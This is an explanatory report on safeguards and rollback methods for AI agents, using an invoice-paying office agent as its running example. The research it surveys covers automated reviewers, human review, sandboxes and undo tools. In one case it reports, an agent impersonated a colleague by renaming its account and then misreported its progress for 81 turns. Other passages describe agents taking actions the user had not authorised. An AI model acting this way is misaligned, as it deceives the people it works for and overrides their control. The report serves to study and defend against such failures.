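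The 84% figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the tool, and describes use inside an AI company. Anthropic does not say how many people or tasks it covers, or how it was counted. Anthropic also calls the reduction safe without reporting how many harmful actions occurred before and after. The figure measures how much less often people were interrupted, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

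The invoice agent would probably gain less from a sandbox. Its spreadsheet fits inside, but its payments and emails have to leave. The manager can either approve the bank's address once, which can let every payment through, including the duplicate, or get a prompt for each payment. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new ability needs configuring. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026), a paper by the makers of a sandbox for coding agents, argues that such environments can be safe enough for software development but not yet for general agents, which are deliberately given their users' mailbox passwords and card numbers.

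### Automated review by a second model

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Wang and colleagues had written in April that no product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but these changes make that claim partly outdated.

According to Anthropic, the original version lets harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For the rest, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and, if the answer is no, reasons through the case more carefully. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

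On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might mistake a request to clean up a piece of work for permission to overwrite its history.

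The automated reviewer did much better than people in the test with 1,053 testers, blocking 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total blocked to just 943. People who saw only the doubtful cases might well check them more carefully than people who had already clicked through 50 routine prompts.

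Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

These results concern dangerous actions, but a wrong payment can look safe. The manager told her agent to pay what is due, and the agent is about to pay the printer firm 3,900 euros. In the original design, the reviewer does not receive what the agent's tools return, so it would have no access to the invoice or the earlier payment and would probably allow the duplicate. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information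 about the environment.

She also needs to know what happens after a block. Claude Code normally looks for a safer route and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is there to approve, the process stops. An invoice agent built this way and running unattended could stop with half of the invoices paid, and she would have to find out which ones.

### What human review costs

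Automated checks can also pass doubtful cases to a person, and the main demand is then on that person's time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 medical audit cases. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Software accepted verdicts at or above a chosen confidence level and sent the rest to a clinician.

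The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. If an agent is unsure in the cases it gets wrong, a will be high, because most of its mistakes go to the clinician.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Accuracy scores don't reflect this difference because they don't measure how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

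The researchers set each confidence level using half of the cases, aiming for 81% to leave a margin, and checked it on the other half. The formula implies that if they had picked cases for review at random, they would have had to review just under half of the cases for either agent to reach 81%.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly. That may be optimistic, given how many errors people missed in the laboratory studies. If reviewers succeeded only 75% of the time, sending them every case would give 75% reliability, below the target. The researchers recognise the problem and propose calculating how good reviewers would have to be for each result to hold.

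A reliability of 76% would be far too low for payments, but the office manager could use the method. She could run 100 old invoices through a test copy, record the agent's confidence in each, and check whether the errors are among the low-confidence ones. The confidence score may be too crude for this. One agent in the study used only five values across 750 cases, which left few possible cutoffs.

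### Checking afterwards without reading code

Some errors will pass every check made beforehand. The manager can look for them as bookkeepers already do, by comparing totals, sampling records, looking in the target system and keeping logs that the agent can't edit. These are good practice, but none of the studies here measured how many of an agent's errors they catch.

Comparing totals works only if one of them comes from a source other than the agent. On the Tuesday of the duplicate payment, the agent's spreadsheet and the bank statement both show 5,290 euros paid. They agree because the agent made the payments and also recorded them in the spreadsheet. A list of what the firm owed, kept by her or confirmed by the suppliers, would total 1,390 euros.

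Checking a random sample often catches repeated errors but usually misses isolated ones. If 10 of 200 rows are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. If only one row is wrong, the chance is one in ten. The operator should therefore check every large payment and every new supplier against the original invoice, and sample the rest.

Looking in the target system means opening the bank's website, the sent folder or the customer's record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this could help. It studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the run's record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The paper concludes that three remedies could address most of the failures: independent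 judges who read the ignored evidence, task requirements fixed at the start, and fresh checks of the agent's beliefs against the real system. It did not test these remedies, and an AI model did the labelling.

In one documented run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. Anyone who opened the chat program could have seen the renamed account.

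Even the final message may not come from an agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the controlling model, and the surrounding software issued a final answer instead. Wang and colleagues found these runs with a simple text search, so the count doesn't depend on the AI labelling.

The most useful logs are kept where the agent cannot change them. For example, the bank keeps its own statement, and a copy of every outgoing email can go automatically to a mailbox that the agent has no login for. A log in the agent's own folder is much less useful because the agent may be able to change it.

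### Whether better checks can replace the operator's skill

The case for relying on better checks is strong when reviewing an agent's actions takes technical skill. The automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and fatigue did not affect it. A manager who can't read a command loses little by letting software check it.

Wang and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even as models improve and make fewer errors, because some decisions require information that only the user has. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask questions improved success on coding tasks by up to 74%.

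Part of this gap is missing data that software can supply. Anthropic now shows its reviewer whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that might discard it. Similarly, a payment checker could catch the printer invoice by looking up the last payment to each supplier. It could not detect that the manager disputed the roofing bill by telephone yesterday unless she recorded the dispute somewhere it could read.

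Better checks can therefore greatly reduce the technical judgement the manager needs, leaving her with questions about her own business, which she is well placed to answer. Setting up the checks is harder, because someone has to discover that a login has too many permissions or that "Needs approval" doesn't always produce a prompt, and knowing the suppliers doesn't help with either. A technical adviser could do this once, before the first real run. But if the firm later takes on a supplier whose invoices are always above the 2,000-euro cap, the cap will block legitimate payments, and whoever raises it needs to know what it was meant to prevent.

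## Technical tests of undoing what an agent did

Some mistakes will get past the payment cap, the permission prompt and the automated reviewer. The office manager's options then depend on what the agent changed, which copies exist, and who has already seen the change or acted on it. Researchers have tested several ways to undo agents' work, mostly on files, databases and tasks prepared for the tests. No operators took part, so the tests show what an undo function can restore, but not whether someone like her would find the function in time.

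### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it takes to recover from them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the invoice agent might do | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Look up an invoice number | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a complete record of the earlier state | Add a row to a private spreadsheet that keeps old versions | Act, then notify |
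| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Order paper that the shop takes back for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Pay an honest supplier twice | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Email one supplier's prices to another | Never act alone |

A double payment belongs in R3 if the supplier has to agree to return the money, even though a refund is a compensating action. A change belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. If suppliers can open the spreadsheet, a wrong row no longer belongs in R1 once one of them reads it.

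The same action can belong to different classes depending on where the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting disappeared in all three browsers, while text that the page saved during typing survived in all three. The browsers' set-ups differed, so these results don't rank them. An agent that closes a tab containing the manager's half-written letter may therefore do no harm or lose the letter for good, depending on the website's design.

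Their software looks up each action in a register of 536 tools and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. The register's labels are drafts and may well be wrong. Sufi rated 148 of the tools himself, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He rated 75 the same as the register did and 67 as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count the chance that an outsider had noticed the change, which an operator would have to decide for her own firm.

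Classifying actions did not reduce the number of approval prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their rules would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before any change. Their rules would have stopped 29 out of 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because they treated visits to web pages as possible data leaks.

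### Snapshots, logs, transactions and sagas

A snapshot is a copy of a file, folder or database at one moment. To undo a mistake, the operator replaces the current version with the copy. Version history allows the same for a single document by keeping earlier versions as people save new ones. Snapshots suit non-experts because the operator doesn't need to know what the agent did, only when things were last right. But restoring a snapshot also removes every other change made since it was taken.

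Software can undo changes more selectively if it keeps a log. Before each change, it records which item it is about to alter and what that item contains. To undo the work, it restores the old values in reverse order, starting with the last change. If it made a change before recording the old value, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of that value.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a transfer between two accounts is interrupted by a crash, for example, the database can cancel the whole group, so money isn't taken from one account without being added to the other. The database can do this only until the program commits the changes, which makes them permanent. Waghmare and Sufi tried to roll back an update made by a database tool for agents, but the tool had already committed the update by the time it returned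 its result. They could restore the old values only because their test program had saved them separately.

The invoice agent's work doesn't fit into one transaction, since no single database controls the firm's spreadsheet, its bank account and a supplier's mailbox. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, which divides a long job into separate transactions and gives each one a compensating action. If the third step fails, the software runs the compensating action for the second step and then the one for the first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent has created a record for a new supplier and then paid the supplier, the software should request a refund before it deletes the record, which contains the supplier's contact details.

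A saga compensates for actions without erasing them, so the bank statement will show both the payment and the refund. If the supplier refuses to return the money, a person has to take over. Agents raise the further problem of who writes the compensating actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes them while planning the job. The operator then relies on a model both to do the work and to specify how to reverse it.

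### How a retry can pay twice

Suppose at six in the morning the software saves a checkpoint containing the spreadsheet and the agent's history. The agent then records the paper supplier's 1,150-euro invoice in the spreadsheet, pays it and emails the supplier to confirm. Before it can move the invoice to the "Processed" folder, the connection to the mailbox fails and the run stops.

| Mechanism | Spreadsheet | Payment | Email |
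|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the snapshot | The new row disappears, along with anything colleagues have added since six | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Undoing from a log | Only the agent's row disappears | Unchanged, though the log may show that it went out | Unchanged, though the log may show that it went out |
| Rolling back a transaction | The row disappears only if it is in a database and not yet committed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
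| Running a saga backwards | The software deletes the row last | The software asks for a refund | The software sends a correction |

The manager can't unsend the email because the supplier's mail server now has a copy, and she has no access to that server. Deleting the message from her sent folder would only destroy her own record of it. The "undo send" button in some mail programs delays a message for a few seconds before sending it, so it can't recall a message that has already left.

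The payment in this example was correct. If someone then restores the six o'clock checkpoint and runs the agent again, the invoice is still in the inbox, the spreadsheet has no row for it, and the agent's history ends before the payment. All three suggest that the invoice is unpaid, so the agent pays another 1,150 euros. The rollback worked as designed, but the firm has paid 2,300 euros for one delivery of paper.

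Wang and colleagues, who examined 95 failed runs, cite two earlier papers that describe how a restored agent in current checkpoint systems can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. They add that the software around agents often keeps no record of which outside actions it has completed.

A unique payment reference can prevent the second payment. Before the first attempt, ordinary software builds the reference from the supplier's number and the invoice number, for example "SUP-0212/INV-7781". The payment service stores it with the payment. When a second request arrives with the same reference, the service returns the first request's result and moves no money.

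Programmers have long protected retries in this way, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's retry may not match the original request, because the model writes the request afresh each time. If the software built the reference from the request's wording, "Paper, October" and "October paper order" would produce two references and two payments. A reference taken from the invoice stays the same however the model words the request.

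The payment service also has to refuse to pay twice on the same reference. The message field on an ordinary bank transfer may only be text for the recipient, in which case the bank will let both payments through. The manager can ask her provider, or send two one-euro payments with the same reference to another of her accounts and see whether both arrive.

Alternatively, the agent can check with the bank before every retry. If the bank's records show 1,150 euros going to the paper supplier since six o'clock, the agent should skip the payment and only repair the spreadsheet. A payment in progress may not appear yet, so if the agent finds no entry, it should wait or ask her before paying. Both protections work after a rollback because the bank or payment service holds the evidence, and restoring the agent's checkpoint can't erase it.

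Neither prevents every duplicate. The reference would have stopped the second payment to the printer firm only if the manager had made the first one, two weeks earlier, through the same service with the same reference.

### Rewinding an agent so that it can finish its task

Much of the research on rollback is about returning a stuck agent to an earlier point so that it can try again. These studies measure success by whether the agent finishes its task.

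*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's history and the files in its working folder before each of the model's decisions. When the agent concludes that it is not making progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the history and files together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

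On MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments with five to 12 requirements each, rewinding raised the share of assignments GPT-5.4 completed from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

One assignment shows how rewinding helps. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay damaged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six damaged files with valid ones. An agent without rewinding tried to recreate the damage, but its files did not match the originals. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs, chose the right setting and finished the assignment.

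An agent's history and files need to be restored together. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's history but left the files as they were, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. Presumably the agents were working from a history that no longer matched their files. The manager could cause a similar mismatch by restoring yesterday's spreadsheet in the middle of an agent's session, so she should at least tell the agent what she has restored.

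*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, Rollback-Induced Reflection. An agent may not detect that it is stuck, so a separate call to the model also reviews the run at intervals. The method is designed to keep lessons that remain true after a rollback and discard those that don't. For example, "The bank rejects payments over 2,000 euros" would still be true, but "I have entered this invoice" would not.

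The tests covered simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools such as web search. With each of three models, the method's average success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than the best rival method's. In the science experiments, one model succeeded in 76.75% of tasks with the full method, 69.37% with rollback alone and 70.48% with the lessons alone. On the questions, however, the strongest of the three models did slightly better with a rival method that kept lessons but did not use rollback.

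These results are weak evidence that an operator's data would be safe. AgentRewind restores only the working folder and can't undo network requests or actions taken through outside services. An agent that emailed the wrong supplier, then rewound and completed its task, could still count as a success. After each failed submission, MettleBench's test software also helped the agents by identifying the first requirement they had missed, whereas nobody tells the invoice agent that the printer firm has already been paid.

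Rewinding also does not fix a bad instruction. An office agent told only to "pay what is due" may pay the printer firm's reminder again after every restore. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess their 95 failed runs. In 35, restoring the agent's own state was judged to be enough. In 56, the fault was judged to be in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements.

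STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud services, comes closer to protecting what belongs to the operator. According to Kang and colleagues, it carries out each repair as a limited transaction and records its actions. It commits or abandons the repair based on a measure of the fault's severity, and an "Undo Agent" reverses the recorded actions if the repair fails. Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect how a repair would be undone only after it has run.

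When an agent keeps information between sessions, that information may also need undoing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on such agents and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or removing it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". They also distinguish an agent's memories from its records of work in progress and from its commitments to the outside world. After the duplicate payment, the invoice agent might have stored a memory that the printer firm bills every two weeks and marked the reminder as settled in its task list, and 3,900 euros would be in the wrong account. A refund corrects only the payment. If the manager leaves the memory in place, the agent may pay the next reminder as well.

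### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a filesystem meant to protect the user's files as well as help the agent. The agent works as usual and sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, altered or deleted, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

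The log makes this possible because it records, for every change, the file's location and where to find the previous contents. When the agent goes back, the software keeps the abandoned changes in the log, so the user can still see what went wrong. The agent can also return to those changes if it went back by mistake.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a tool for tidying code that also deleted documents. Claude Code on its own caused the damage in ten and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, the same model detected and reversed the damage in eight. OpenAI's Codex asked for approval every time, but its prompts showed only the command, not its hidden effect.

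In the other three tasks, the model saw the changes but treated them as part of the job. One command copied a project's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, which the model accepted as normal for publishing software. YoloFS was still holding these changes back, so a user could have rejected them. Users might not have done so, given how many errors people missed in the laboratory studies. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is harder to spot in a larger project.

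Holding changes back did not interfere with ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

YoloFS runs only on Linux and works with programmers' agents, so the office manager is unlikely to install it. She can look for other products that also have the agent work on a copy, show her a list of what changed, and let only her accept the changes. The same principle applies when the agent prepares a payment and she releases it at the bank.

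### Restoring without losing later work

If the manager restores Monday's version of the spreadsheet to remove amounts the agent got wrong on Tuesday, she also loses the rows a colleague added on Wednesday.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four text files. The agent's tool edited each file, and sometimes a second edit followed before they tried to undo the first. The results were the same for all four files.

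| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| An edit to another paragraph | Later work lost | No change: left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| An edit to the same line | Later work lost | No change: left for a person | No change: left for a person |

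They found the same problem in a database. An agent's tool created a table, and a new row was then added to it. When they undid the agent's work by deleting the table, they also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, which the usual test of a rollback would count as a perfect result.

Their tests made one change at a time, so they don't show what happens when a colleague is typing while the manager restores the file. She can avoid most of the risk by saving a copy of the current version, opening Monday's version as a separate file, and copying from it into the live spreadsheet only the cells that the agent got wrong. This takes longer than pressing "restore", but if she makes a mistake, she still has both versions. She also has to correct anything that used the wrong amounts, such as a total in a colleague's report.

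### Refusing actions that have no undo

Another approach is to stop an agent from doing anything it couldn't reverse. Before each change, Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, searches a handwritten catalogue for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence. POLAR does not carry out the reversal, either to restore anything or to test whether it would work.

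They tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents' average scores for completing tasks improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, scores mostly fell, and one model's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may reasonably want.

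The gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model at the airline, a version of POLAR with almost no reversal routes in its catalogue blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may simply score better when they make fewer changes. The scores also measure only completed tasks, so we can't tell from them how many bad actions POLAR stopped.

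A ban on irreversible actions would also stop the invoice agent from sending payments and emails, which is its job. Reversibility is more useful to the manager for deciding which actions she should approve herself.

### Undo functions and backups

Many products already include some form of undo. Replit's app builder has checkpoints and Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files, and both features helped recover data in the incidents described earlier. But these features restore only what the product stores. Going back to an earlier version of a spreadsheet doesn't recall the emails an agent sent from it, and an app builder's checkpoint can't reverse a charge to a customer's card.

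Even a single product can leave gaps in what can be undone. Git, which programmers rely on, doesn't record files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with the other files. Another tool's undo function could have a similar weakness if it recorded only the edits the agent made with the tool's own editor, not changes made by other commands.

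The time available for recovery varies widely. In the incidents, iCloud kept deleted files for 30 days and Railway kept deleted storage for 48 hours. This period starts when the agent deletes something, even if the operator notices later. If the manager checks her files once a week, a 30-day limit leaves her at least three weeks to act, but a 48-hour limit could run out before she looks. She should be able to find out from the product's help pages or support staff what the limit is for her own account, whether restoring replaces the current version, and whether someone using the agent's login can delete the saved versions.

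The last of these matters most because a backup that the agent can delete may disappear along with the original, as happened at PocketOS. If the manager keeps a second copy in an account the agent can't open, it is safest for that account to fetch the spreadsheet, so that the agent's side never needs access to the backup. She should also keep copies from several dates, because if each night's copy replaces the previous one, a row the agent overwrites on Tuesday will be wrong in the backup by Wednesday morning.

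Grigorev could see his last backup listed but couldn't open it. A backup might also be empty, lack a sheet that someone added last month, or need a password that only a former employee knew, and the only way to find out is to restore it. Every few months, the manager can restore the previous night's copy as a new file, compare its row count and total with the live spreadsheet, look up a few invoices, and note how long the test took. If the test includes the mailbox, she should switch the agent off first, because it may treat old invoices that reappear in the inbox as new when it runs at six the next morning.
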